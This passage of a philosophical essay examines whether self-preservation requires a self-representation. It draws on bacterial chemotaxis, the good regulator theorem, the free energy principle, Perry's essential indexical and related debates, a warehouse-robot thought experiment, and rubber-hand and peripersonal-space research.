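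Someone with a generous view of representation may still count Aer as a very simple self-representation. The behaviour claim would still fail, because it covers *all* self-preserving behaviour and the pathway for aspartate works without Aer. Behaviour alone also would not show which kind of receptor was responsible. According to the review *Bacterial aerotaxis* (2026), some receptors that guide bacteria toward oxygen respond to the cell's energy supply, while others bind oxygen directly.

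Egbert and colleagues show that a cell could do without receptors. In their computer model, a simulated bacterium uses material and energy from its surroundings to make a catalyst that speeds up its own production. The more catalyst the bacterium contains, the more often it tumbles. It therefore stays roughly in place when its metabolism is running well and swims away when it is starving. The catalyst keeps the metabolism going, and it steers the cell only because the motors happen to be sensitive to it. The model shows that such a mechanism can work but does not establish that any bacterium uses it. Using a later model, Egbert (2013) found in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* that responding only to metabolism fails to keep a cell alive in some situations, as does responding only to the surroundings. A simple switch between the two was enough to combine them.

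### The boundary a cell makes for itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the organisation of a living cell autopoiesis, or self-production. The cell's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's ingredients from drifting apart. This gives a principled way to say where a living thing ends. An observer can draw a line around a cloud or a city wherever is convenient, but a cell continually produces its own boundary and dies if it stops.

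The philosopher Evan Thompson builds an account of the self on this idea. According to the textbook lecture *Beyond illusions*, he calls a cell a self-specifying system because it defines itself against its environment and acts to maintain that separation. He also thinks a cell makes sense of its surroundings, in that some things matter to its survival and others do not. But he does not think this is enough for a cell to designate *itself* as a self, which he thinks requires the ability to recognise oneself as a subject of experience and to project oneself into the past and future. His account therefore describes a bounded organism, the first of the five senses of "self", without attributing a self-representation to it.

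Some biologists and philosophers attribute cognition, and even sentience, to single cells. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, holds that every living thing is cognitive, and credits bacteria with minimal sentience because they approach what is good for them and avoid what is bad. Her account does not support the behaviour claim, because one can accept all of it and still deny that a bacterium represents itself. She defines information as a difference that makes a difference to how a system regulates its dealings with its environment, and says explicitly that this does not presuppose representation.

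### The good regulator theorem

A mathematical argument seems to rule out any example of this kind. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that regulation requires modelling. Self-preservation is regulation of one's own body. If their title is right, anything that regulates its own body well must be a model of that body, so *E. coli* must contain an undiscovered self-model.

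The theorem concerns a system with a set of possible states, *S*, and a regulator with a set of possible actions, *R*. Each combination of state and action produces an outcome in a third set, *Z*. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy follows a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*, which assigns exactly one action to each state.

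A hypothetical cell has to keep its volume steady as the saltiness of the water around it changes. The table gives the outcome of each action in each environment.

| Surroundings | Cell expels water | Cell does nothing | Cell draws water in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute | Normal | Swollen | Burst |
| Balanced | Shrunken | Normal | Swollen |
| Salty | Badly shrunken | Shrunken | Normal |

If the three kinds of surroundings are equally common, a cell that does nothing is swollen, normal or shrunken a third of the time each, and the entropy of its size is about 1.58 bits. A cell that expels water in dilute surroundings, does nothing in balanced ones and takes in water in salty ones is always normal, so the entropy is zero. That rule is the mapping that the theorem guarantees exists.

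The proof starts with a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. This regulator is not optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by more often taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator can therefore alternate between actions in a given state only if they have the same outcome. For example, a cell with two equally good pumps for expelling water could choose between them at random and do just as well. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such a regulator would not be a model in their sense, but they set it aside as unnecessarily complex. So the theorem does not cover every good regulator, despite the title.

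More importantly for the behaviour claim, a mapping from states to actions need not contain a representation. The cell needs some way to expel water when its surroundings are dilute, and a gate in the membrane that opens under tension would do. If the gate stuck shut, the cell would burst, but nothing in it would have misrepresented the water. The cell could also have a state whose job was to indicate dilution, and which could be wrong, but the theorem does not require one.

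The mapping can even be completely uninformative. Suppose the cell had a wall stiff enough to keep its volume normal in all three kinds of surroundings. Every state would then map to the same "action", having a wall. The wall would be a perfect regulator and, by the letter of the theorem, a model of the water around it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics, since people who build models normally try to reconstruct what is going on in a system. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly argues that this theorem and a related principle in control engineering define an internal model so permissively that the definition covers systems that do not use one, so neither gives evidence that models are needed.

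The theorem is also a poor description of staying alive because it measures regulation by entropy, which is low whenever outcomes are constant, even if they are harmful. A regulator that held an animal at a steady but fatal temperature would score as well as one that kept it healthy.

Conant and Ashby themselves drew a conclusion about the brain's model of its environment, not of itself. In their example of a cow, the regulated system is the animal's own body. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but it can act only after the error has occurred. Sensors in the cow's skin also respond to cold air, and they trigger heating so early that the temperature in the brain rises before it begins to fall. This second kind of regulation is better, and it depends on responding to the cause of a disturbance. It requires information about the wind, and a representation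 of the cow would not help.

### Reading beliefs into a regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that does cover every good regulator, including one that cannot observe its whole environment. They define a "good set" as the combinations of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combinations that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues then show that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly as signals come in.

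A thermostat illustrates the construction. Suppose a room should stay between 19 and 25 degrees, and it warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 24 or above. If the heater starts on with the room between 19 and 23 degrees, or off with the room between 21 and 25, the temperature will always stay within the range for the heater's current state. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 23 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 25. Each minute, the belief assigned to the heater's new state follows from the previous belief and the new temperature reading.

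Unlike Conant and Ashby's mapping, these beliefs can be false. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 degrees while the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" something untrue. But the belief depends on the observer's choices about where the agent ends, what it is trying to achieve and which collection of safe combinations to use. Virgo and colleagues say that a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same device. They do not regard the choices as arbitrary, since real patterns in the system's behaviour make some interpretations possible and rule out others. Even so, a system can be open to such an interpretation without having an internal state whose function is to represent something.

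They also accept that some of the resulting models are trivial. A doorstop regulates the position of a door but has only one state, so it can be interpreted under the theorem as having only one belief, which never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue, and the model attributed to her would reflect what she has found out. Most simple organisms presumably fall in between, and the theorem does not establish where the interpretation starts to be worth taking seriously.

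The result gives the behaviour claim even less support when an organism regulates itself. Virgo and colleagues allow the good set to consist of the agent's own states, such as a safe range of body temperatures, but the model that the theorem attributes to the agent is still a model of its environment. The most general version of the theorem now available therefore implies that an organism that keeps itself alive must be interpretable as having beliefs about the world, but not that it must be interpretable as having beliefs about itself.

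A defender can respond by moving the boundary, treating the brain as the agent and the rest of the body as part of its environment. The same theorem then implies that the brain has a model of the body, which would resemble Damasio's protoself. But the theorem would apply to the brain because of how we had divided the animal, and the model might be as trivial as the doorstop's. Anatomists and physiologists would have to determine whether a brain really contains body maps, and a bacterium has no obvious place to draw a similar boundary.

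### Persisting as a kind of self-modelling

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes a more ambitious argument for the behaviour claim in *Life as we know it* (2013). He starts with any system that stays distinct from its surroundings. Such a system has what statisticians call a Markov blanket, a set of states through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. A cell's blanket would include its receptors and its motors. To go on existing, the system must keep returning to a limited range of states, and Friston argues that we can describe any system that does so as if it were modelling the causes of what happens at its blanket.

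The central quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a given kind of thing is in a given state. If a fish spends 99.9 per cent of its time in water, being in water has a surprisal of about 0.001 and being on land has one of about 6.9. Free energy is surprisal plus a non-negative term that measures how far the system's implicit estimate of the outside world is from the best possible estimate. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprisal low, and a fish that does so stays in the water. On this reading, the probabilities that describe a typical fish are a model of a fish, and a living fish produces evidence for that model by continuing to be a fish. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this "self-evidencing".

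If modelling oneself involves only this, then everything that stays alive models itself, and the behaviour claim is true by definition. Calling the fish a model of itself just means that it remains in the states typical of fish. What Segall, Block and Berg discovered about methyl groups therefore doesn't support the claim, and no discovery about methyl groups could have counted against it. The probabilities are also part of the theorist's description. A biologist can write down how often fish are in water without supposing that any part of a fish records this.

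Friston's followers can fairly answer that the mathematics has led to more specific proposals. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) proposes that a mechanism in the upper brainstem extends ordinary homeostasis, and that we feel rising uncertainty as unpleasure and falling uncertainty as pleasure. That is a claim about particular brains, and evidence could count against it. But the more specific such proposals become, the fewer persisting things they apply to. *Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) reserves self-consciousness for systems whose models extend far enough in time to cover the consequences of actions not yet taken. This gives some support to the planning claim, since such models are for planning, but none to the behaviour claim, because the chemotaxis pathway responds only to the past few seconds and does not model the future.

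### Learning to look after oneself

Bacterial chemotaxis is inherited, but animals also learn to care for themselves. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), shows how an animal could learn where to find water in a new place without any idea of itself as thirsty. Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by reward. Most theories of it take the rewards as given, but Keramati and Gutkin derive them from the state of the body.

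Each vital quantity, such as water or temperature, has a set point. The animal's "drive", *D*, measures how far its vital quantities are from their set points taken together, with large deviations weighing more than proportionally. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = *D* before the action − *D* after it

One version of their formula calculates drive by raising each deviation to the fourth power, adding the results and taking the square root. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and otherwise fine. Its drive is √81, or 9. A drink that supplies one unit lowers the drive to √16, or 4, and the reward is the drop in drive, which is 5. When the animal is only one unit short, the same drink takes the drive from 1 to 0 and has a reward of 1. When it is not short at all, the drink pushes it past its set point and has a reward of −1. If the animal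 is three units short of both water and food, the drink has a reward of only about 2.9, because so much of the drive comes from hunger.

An animal that repeats whatever has brought it reward will now learn to seek water when it is dehydrated and to stop when it has had enough. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the animal values earlier rewards more than later ones, maximizing its reward is equivalent to minimizing its deviations over time. The animal can also learn to respond before a disturbance affects it, as with the heating in Conant and Ashby's cow. Keramati and Gutkin apply the model to experiments in which rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The rats began to warm themselves when the cue appeared, before the alcohol had cooled them.

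A learner of this kind needs measurements of its vital quantities, set points to compare them with and a record of which actions have been rewarding, but it does not need to represent the organism they belong to. The drive is the most plausible exception, because it sums up in one number how the whole body is doing. The drive could even be wrong in a real animal. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals estimate what food will do for them from its taste, before digestion, which would explain why a sweetener with no calories can be rewarding. By a generous standard, the drive may therefore be a rudimentary self-representation. It is not much of a self-model, though, because a single number contains no information about where the body is, what shape it has or what could happen to it next.

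### Infected bacteria that kill themselves

Natural selection usually favours traits that keep the individual cell alive, as in the examples so far, but it can favour a cell's death when a virus infects it. Viruses called phages multiply inside bacteria and then burst them, releasing copies that infect nearby cells. *Cyclic GMP–AMP signalling protects bacteria against viral infection* (Cohen et al., 2019) describes a defence in which an infected cell produces a signalling molecule that activates an enzyme, which breaks down the cell's own inner membrane. The cell dies before the new phages are complete, so its neighbours, which are often close relatives carrying the same genes, escape infection. Microbiologists call such defences abortive infection.

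The cell often gives up very little by dying, since the phage would have killed it anyway, and this helps to explain how the defence could evolve. But the benefit still goes to other cells. Fukuyo, Sasaki and Kobayashi (2012), in *Success of a suicidal defense strategy against infection in a structured habitat*, tested the idea with bacterial populations and simulations. The strategy of dying on infection succeeded when the population was spread out in space, so that neighbouring cells were likely to be kin, but failed when the population was thoroughly mixed.

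The machinery resembles that of chemotaxis, with a detector, a chemical messenger and a target for the messenger. Whereas the messenger in chemotaxis acts on a motor to help the cell find food, here it activates an enzyme that destroys the membrane, which on the autopoietic account is the boundary that makes the cell an individual. Neither pathway needs a part that represents the cell, because selection acts on the effects of the response. Those effects include the survival of relatives, so even in *E. coli* a protective mechanism may have evolved to preserve something other than the single cell that contains it.

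## Whether protecting oneself requires a first-person thought

A bacterium stays alive without any beliefs about who it is, but a person who works out that she is in danger and decides what to do may be different. Many philosophers have held that she cannot protect herself without a first-person thought, a thought about herself as herself, of the kind she would express with "I". They call such thoughts *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". If they are right, the planning claim, that foresighted self-preservation requires a self-representation, follows because a first-person thought is a self-representation.

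### The bear and the trail of sugar

In *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), the philosopher John Perry imagines that a bear is about to attack him, and that he and a companion both believe this. Although they believe the same thing about the same man, Perry rolls up in a ball and the companion runs for help. If each of them instead thinks "A bear is about to attack me", they both roll up, even though one belief is about Perry and the other is about his companion.

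In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". In a variation, he sees himself in a set of mirrors and doesn't recognise himself. He can point at his reflection and say truly, "He is making a mess", but this belief would make him walk faster.

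Perry calls the "I" in such cases an essential indexical. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. The "I" is essential because no substitute explains why he stopped. "I came to believe that John Perry was making a mess" explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was de Gaulle, the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have made him stop too. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi" has the same problem, because he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. If he had shaved and gone to a different shop but forgotten both, the description would not even have fitted him.

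Applied to self-protection, the argument is:

1. A person can believe that someone is in danger, under any name or description that fits her, without realising that she is that person.
2. Until she realises it, she will not do what she would normally do to protect herself.
3. So beliefs that use only names and descriptions never fully explain why someone protects herself.
4. What they leave out is a first-person thought.
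5. Protecting oneself therefore requires a first-person thought.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis supports the first premise with an extreme case. Two gods know every fact about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis doesn't put his gods in danger, but if the tallest mountain were about to collapse, both would know it and neither would know whether he should move. More facts about the world would not help, because they already know them all.

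Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. On this theory, self-protection requires first-person thought, but so does any belief. The first-person thoughts that matter for self-preservation are a narrower kind, those that identify which inhabitant of the world the thinker is.

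The third step of the argument is the doubtful one. In every example, someone makes the mistake of not connecting two ways of thinking about herself. The examples show that she needs a first-person thought to correct the mistake, but not that a creature that could never make it needs one too. Morgan (2023) describes a further doubt, that the examples may have little to do with "I". Any explanation of an action can fail if one name is replaced with another for the same thing. A man who wants to meet Cicero may stay in his seat when he hears that Tully has arrived, because he doesn't know they are the same person, but nobody concludes from this that thoughts that use the name "Cicero" are a special class.

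Perry does not accept the conclusion either. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he says many readers misunderstood him. He meant that an indexical can be essential for conveying information. When Jane tells her office-mate "The meeting starts now", the word "now" explains why she is rushing off. He did not claim that Jane needed an inner counterpart of the word to go.

### Creatures that never have to mention themselves

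In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry argued that a thought can concern something that no part of the thought represents. His example is an isolated people, the Z-landers, who talk about the weather but have no idea that there are other places. When they think "It is raining", their thought concerns Z-land, because rain in Z-land makes it true. But they don't need to represent Z-land, because they never have to distinguish its weather from the weather elsewhere. Similarly, a creature's information can concern the creature without representing it, if the creature never has to tell itself apart from others.

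Perry, in *Self-Concepts*, says that when a hen sees a kernel of corn in front of her, she gets information about herself as well as about the corn. Anyone describing what she has learned needs a word for the hen, but she doesn't need one to think it. If she spoke English, she could think, "Lo, a piece of corn." *Self-concernment without self-reference* similarly proposes that the content of such an experience leaves out the subject and is true or false relative to whoever has it. "Corn ahead" could then be true for one hen and false for another.

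The hen can act on this information because of how her senses and movements fit together. Perry's 2022 paper describes a man who sees a waiter put a full mug of beer on his table. He learns what is in front of *him* by seeing the mug, and he brings the beer to *his* lips by reaching out in the usual way. The same design works in millions of animals, each of which learns about its own surroundings and moves its own body. Bacterial chemotaxis is even simpler, whether or not one counts the cell's signals as representations.

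The arrangement fails when people get information about themselves in the form in which they normally get information about others. The mirrors in the supermarket gave Perry such information, and names, maps and news reports can do the same.

### Millikan's active name for oneself

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Ruth Millikan (1990) agrees that people think about themselves in a special way, but denies that this way of thinking is indexical. A reader has to find out who wrote a postcard to understand the "I" on it, but Millikan never has to find out who her thoughts about herself refer to. Her mental term for herself, which she writes "@RM", always refers to her, so it works more like a name than like the word "I".

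Millikan's mental name for herself, "@RM", differs from other names in what it does. She says that it stands for a person whose behaviour she knows how to control directly. If she had amnesia, she might also have an ordinary mental name, "Ruth Millikan", that she had not connected to "@RM". If she then heard that a bear was approaching Ruth Millikan, she would stay sitting in the berry patch. Once she connected the two names, she would run, because the news would now be attached to the name that guides her movements.

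On this account, self-protection may still involve a self-representation, since "@RM" stands for the person who uses it. But in a revised version of the essay, Millikan suspects that people's intentions do not routinely represent the self. She compares intentions to the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to nectar. The dance shows the nectar's direction relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of it stands for either, and no change to it could make it show a direction relative to the moon instead. Similarly, a person's intentions guide only her own actions, so they don't need a part that specifies whose actions to guide, just as people who tell themselves "And now to bed" don't say who is going.

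### François under the table

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attack the argument most directly. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), they describe a man called François who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet, and they compare two explanations of his action.

| | With first-person thoughts | Without first-person thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the danger | François is about to be shot, and I am François, so I am about to be shot | François is about to be shot |
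| Desire | That I not be shot | That François not be shot |
| Belief about the way out | If I duck under the table, I will not be shot | If François ducks under the table, he will not be shot |
| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

Cappelen and Dever think that the second explanation can be complete. One objection is that a bystander with exactly the same beliefs and desires would not duck. They reply that "François ducks" is something only François can do. In their Action Inventory Model, an agent forms many intentions about the world, compares them with the actions available to it, and acts only on those that match. They claim only that this model is possible, not that people work this way, because the thesis they are attacking says that *every* action requires a first-person thought.

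Cappelen and Dever also describe a robot called Robbie, which plots objects on a map centred on the middle of the Earth. It plots itself too, as one object among many, with the label "R". To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance and moves the book. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie acts without knowing which object it is. One could reply that the program treats R differently from everything else, and that this amounts to a first-person belief. They answer that if a first-person belief is just whatever produces action, the thesis that action requires one is true by definition. Even so, R is a self-representation, and it looks much like Millikan's active name. Robbie is therefore evidence against the claim that action requires first-person thoughts, but not against the planning claim.

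The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that explanations like the second one are always incomplete. According to Cappelen and Dever, he regards his argument in *Understanding 'I'* as the real basis of the tradition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* summarises it, an explanation is incomplete if an agent could have all the attitudes it lists and still not act. François could have all the attitudes in the right-hand column and still not duck if he believed he was someone else.

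A mistaken belief about who he is can stop François from acting, but it doesn't follow that he needs a correct one whenever he acts. Paralysis would also stop him from ducking, and nobody thinks that ducking requires a belief that one is not paralysed. If the name in his beliefs is an active name in Millikan's sense, it is not clear that he can make the mistake at all, since he would have to believe that he was not himself.

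Stephan Torre raises a problem for the model. In his example, David's trousers are on fire and Susan is standing nearby. Without her knowledge, her neurons are wirelessly connected to the part of David's brain that controls movement. "David stops, drops and rolls" is therefore an action available to her, but she doesn't make him do it. Torre concludes that to perform an available action, an agent must also believe that it is one of her own.

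Cappelen and Dever accept that the case is possible, but reply that people sometimes do things they believe they can't do. An exhausted ultramarathon runner may be certain that she can't finish, and finish anyway. They suggest that habit explains the difference between David and Susan, since he is used to moving his body and she has never practised moving it. They admit that this is only a sketch.

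Dilip Ninan objects that François and a bystander can both duck, so the model still has to explain why only François does. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who share beliefs and desires needn't act the same way under every description. For example, two people with the same beliefs might not both do something dangerous, because only one of them is in a dangerous place.

Other defenders of first-person thought appeal to practical reasoning, which seems to be about what *I* am to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an intention could instead have the content "to duck", with no subject, much like Millikan's "And now to bed".

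Time may provide a better case for an essential indexical, though needing to know when to act is different from needing to know who one is. François has to duck *now*, and a belief that someone will shoot at noon won't move him if he has lost track of the time. Because the time keeps changing while the thinker stays the same person, a fixed inner name for the present could not replace "now". The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Morgan finds this argument convincing, although he rejects Bermúdez's argument about "I". Millikan's answer is that the time of a thought can represent the time it is about, just as the time of a beaver's warning splash represents the time of the danger.

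### A controller with one body, then with several

Suppose ten carts in a warehouse share a map, and a controller inside unit 7 can move only unit 7. A crate starts to slip from a shelf, and the map shows "unit 7 is about to be struck". The controller calculates that unit 7 would be safe two metres further back, finds "move unit 7 back" on its list of commands, and sends it. If the crate had been falling toward unit 3, the controller would have found no matching command and done nothing. The controller protects itself without any state that means "I am unit 7", because an engineer has already connected the label "unit 7" to the right motors.

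The controller still uses a label for the cart that contains it, but it could do without one if it relied on its own sensors instead of the shared map. A program that predicted "impact here in two seconds" and chose a way out would always be predicting impacts on the same cart, as the hen always sees what is in front of the same hen. By Millikan's reasoning, "here" need not represent the cart, since nothing in the program could vary to make it refer to another cart, though one could argue that it does. Some idealised planning agents go further and leave themselves out of their world-model.

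Now suppose the controller can move all ten carts by radio. If its task is to keep every cart safe, it still doesn't need to identify itself, because it will move unit 7 out of danger exactly as it would move unit 3. It needs to identify itself only if crates are falling toward both carts, there is time to move just one, and it is supposed to save itself. A programmer could add the rule "unit 7 first", but that rule protects unit 7 whether or not the controller is inside it. If engineers moved the controller to unit 3, it would still move unit 7 first, and the crate would hit the cart it was in.

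To protect itself wherever it is, the controller has to find out which cart on the map contains it. It could move each cart slightly and check which movement its own motion sensor detects. If the sensor detects unit 3's movement, the controller can store the result as "this is unit 3". That state's function is to pick out the system that contains it, and the state can be wrong, for instance if someone bumped the controller's cart during the test. The state therefore meets both conditions for being a representation.

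Perry gives a human example of the same problem. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, and still doesn't know who or where he is. Lewis points out that books can help Lingens only because he also has perceptual beliefs about his own situation, which he can compare with what he reads. For the controller, the motion sensor plays the role of these perceptual beliefs.

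A system needs to identify itself when its information covers several individuals, its safety depends on treating one of them differently, and its design doesn't already determine which one it is. It doesn't need to if it senses only its own surroundings and its actions move only its own body. People face both situations. A pedestrian leaping away from a car doesn't have to work out who is in danger, but a patient reading a list of people exposed to an infection has to recognise her own name.

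Even then, the thought that identifies a system can contain very little. "This is unit 3" picks out one cart from ten, but it doesn't represent where the cart ends or imply that it will exist tomorrow. Similarly, Perry can use "I am making a mess" to identify which shopper to stop without representing what kind of thing he is. Lewis treats the properties that people ascribe to themselves as belonging to segments of a person's life, so "I am in danger" could be true of the present segment alone. Even someone who denied that a persisting self lies behind her thoughts would need to recognize that the leaking sack was in her own cart in order to stop the mess.

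## Whether the sense of a bounded body comes before the protection of it

Perry had to work out that the torn sack was in his own cart, but people pull a hand out of a flame without first working out whose it is. The hand already feels like their own. People may guard a body because they experience it as theirs, or evolution may have equipped them to guard a particular body, which feels like theirs for that reason. Dennett's slogan about control and care supports the second explanation, and Albahari similarly claims that desire creates the sense of a boundary.

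To choose between these explanations, we need to distinguish four things that normally occur together: a representation of the body, the feeling that the body is one's own (which philosophers call the sense of ownership), a feeling of urgency, and protective behaviour. In illusions and after brain damage, some of these sometimes occur without the others.

### The bodyguard hypothesis

The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont argues that protection comes first. She begins by rejecting simpler accounts of bodily ownership. Having sensations in a limb isn't enough to make it feel like one's own. *Mind the body (3) What is the experience of bodily ownership?* describes a man with somatoparaphrenia, a delusion in which people with brain damage deny that one of their limbs belongs to them. He complained of acute pain in what he called a prosthesis, and pointed to his own left arm. Control can't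 fully explain ownership either, because many paralysed people still feel that the limb they can't move is theirs. Even awareness of the body's edges is not enough, because someone could be aware of a boundary and of things happening inside it without knowing which side of it was her.

De Vignemont's answer is that the body on one side of the boundary matters to the person's survival. She proposes that the brain contains a protective body map, which it uses to defend the body. According to Bermúdez's review of her 2018 book *Mind the Body*, her "bodyguard hypothesis" is that people experience a body part as their own if this map includes it. A separate working map guides reaching and grasping. After people have used a long mechanical grabber for a while, they move as if their arm had grown, so the working map seems to have come to include the tool. But they don't protect the tool as they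 protect a hand, just as a cook will put a spoon into boiling soup but not a finger.

The second part of the hypothesis is about what ownership feels like. De Vignemont compares it to meeting a friend after many years. We see the friend's face, and we also have a feeling of familiarity that reflects what the friend means to us. Similarly, she thinks, the sense of ownership is an awareness of the body's special value for our survival. On her view, a person doesn't first feel that a hand is hers and then start to care about it. Bermúdez traces the idea to John Locke, who held that the self is concerned for itself as far as its consciousness of pleasure and pain extends.

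The protective map meets both conditions for being a self-representation, since its function is to track the body and it can track the wrong thing. So the bodyguard hypothesis implies that people can protect themselves without first *feeling* that their bodies are their own, but not that they can do so without representing their bodies.

De Vignemont finds some support in people who have been unable to feel pain since birth. If the protective map needs pain to develop, such people should feel detached from their bodies, and some do. One patient compared his body to a car, which can be used, dented and repaired but isn't the person inside. Some of these patients also burn or bite themselves. In a reply to a reader of her post, however, de Vignemont suggested that they may have less confidence that their bodies are theirs "and thus less urge to protect" them, which puts ownership before protection.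 The patients lack pain, protective habits and a normal sense of ownership from early life, so it is hard to tell which deficit caused which.

### Neurons that defend the space near the body

Some cells in a monkey's brain respond both to a touch on the left cheek and to the sight of something approaching it. Such cells cover the region around the body that neuroscientists call peripersonal space. *The origin of smiling, laughing, and crying* reports that when experimenters electrically stimulated a cluster of these cells, the monkey's eyelids closed, faster on the left, and the skin of its cheek bunched up toward the eye. *Parietal maps of visual signals for bodily action planning* reports that stimulating one region of the parietal cortex also made monkeys pull back their heads, raise their shoulders and move their arms protectively, much as they do in response to a puff of air. Nothing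 was approaching the monkeys, so activity in these areas can produce defensive movements by itself, though it is unknown whether the monkeys felt any alarm.

Researchers can measure a similar margin of safety in people. They present unpleasant stimuli at different distances from the body and record how strongly people react, as *Defending the Body Without Sensing the Body Position* explains. Responses grow gradually as an object gets closer, and they also depend on whether the person is walking or holding a tool, whether the object is pleasant or unpleasant, and who else is there. In *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, Bufacchi and Iannetti (2018) propose many overlapping fields and reject the idea of a line around the body with danger inside it and safety outside. The fields reflect how valuable or harmful it would be for an object to touch a particular part of the body.

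Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, in *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, show how such fields could arise through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in Keramati and Gutkin's model of thirst. An artificial neural network learns the value of each action in each situation, using a rule that settles on:

value of an action = immediate reward + *γ* × value of the best action at the next step

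Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a wasp is flying toward a limb that can't move, a sting is worth −8 points, and *γ* is 0.5. The value of staying put is −8 when the wasp is about to land, −4 one step earlier and −2 the step before that. Plotted around the limb, these values form a zone of danger that fades with distance, though nobody programmed one. In other simulations, the network could also move left or right, and had to reach for an apple and avoid a snake. In a talk, Iannetti says the theory assumes only that agents get rewards from touching things and that they act to maximise those rewards.

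The simulation defines what counts as touching the limb, so the network never has to learn which limb is its own, just as the warehouse controller's commands could move only one cart. An agent can therefore acquire something like peripersonal space without a sense of being bounded. The model doesn't explain why a limb feels like one's own, and de Vignemont could accept it as an account of how the body acquires value before the agent feels that the body is its own.

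### Threatening a rubber hand

In the rubber-hand illusion, a participant's real hand is hidden behind a screen while a rubber hand lies in view. An experimenter brushes both hands. Many participants say the rubber hand feels like their own when the strokes are synchronous, but far fewer do when they are out of time. *Body ownership and response to threat* recounts that Armel and Ramachandran found in 2003 that "injuring" the rubber hand after synchronous strokes produced a strong skin conductance response, a brief rise in sweating that indicates arousal.

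Ehrsson, Wiech and colleagues (2007), in *Threatening a rubber hand that you feel is yours elicits a cortical anxiety response*, scanned participants' brains while threatening the rubber hand. This produced about as much activity in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex as threatening the real hand did. These areas are associated with anxiety and with sensing the inside of the body. The more strongly participants felt that the rubber hand was theirs, the stronger this activity was. The threat also activated motor areas, which Ehrsson and colleagues interpreted as an urge to pull the hand away.

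In a later version, both the real hand and the rubber hand were in view, and participants felt they had an extra hand. *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm* (2011) reports that, in 44 people, threatening the rubber hand caused significantly more sweating after synchronous strokes than after asynchronous ones (*p* = 0.001). When the experimenter threatened the real hand instead, the type of stroking made no significant difference (*p* = 0.534). So the response to threat can extend to a false limb without weakening for the real one.

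These experiments can be read in two ways. The more obvious reading is that ownership comes before protection, since the brushing makes the rubber hand feel owned and the alarm follows. De Vignemont can say instead that the brushing adds the hand to the protective map, which then produces both the feeling and the alarm. That would also explain why the two vary together. To separate these accounts, an experimenter would need to change the protective map directly and see whether the feeling of ownership changed with it.

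The measures also have limits. Sweating isn't protective behaviour, and neither is brain activity in someone lying still in a scanner. *The virtual-hand illusion* (Ma and Hommel, 2013) points out that people also react when they see others in danger, so alarm at a knife need not mean that the hand feels like one's own. Comparing the two kinds of brushing partly addresses this problem, because the hand and the threat are the same in both. Bermúdez objects that the illusion may not be a good guide to the ordinary sense of ownership, because that sense leads people to judge that their real hands are theirs, and participants never judge this of the rubber hand.

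Researchers now use threats to study body ownership in animals, which can't answer questionnaires. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* (2025) discusses how to adapt the method for mice, which can't be expected to know that knives are sharp. Threats make sense as a way to detect ownership, but researchers who treat a defensive reaction as the sign of ownership can't use that test to find an animal that feels ownership of a limb but doesn't defend it.

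### Limbs that people disown

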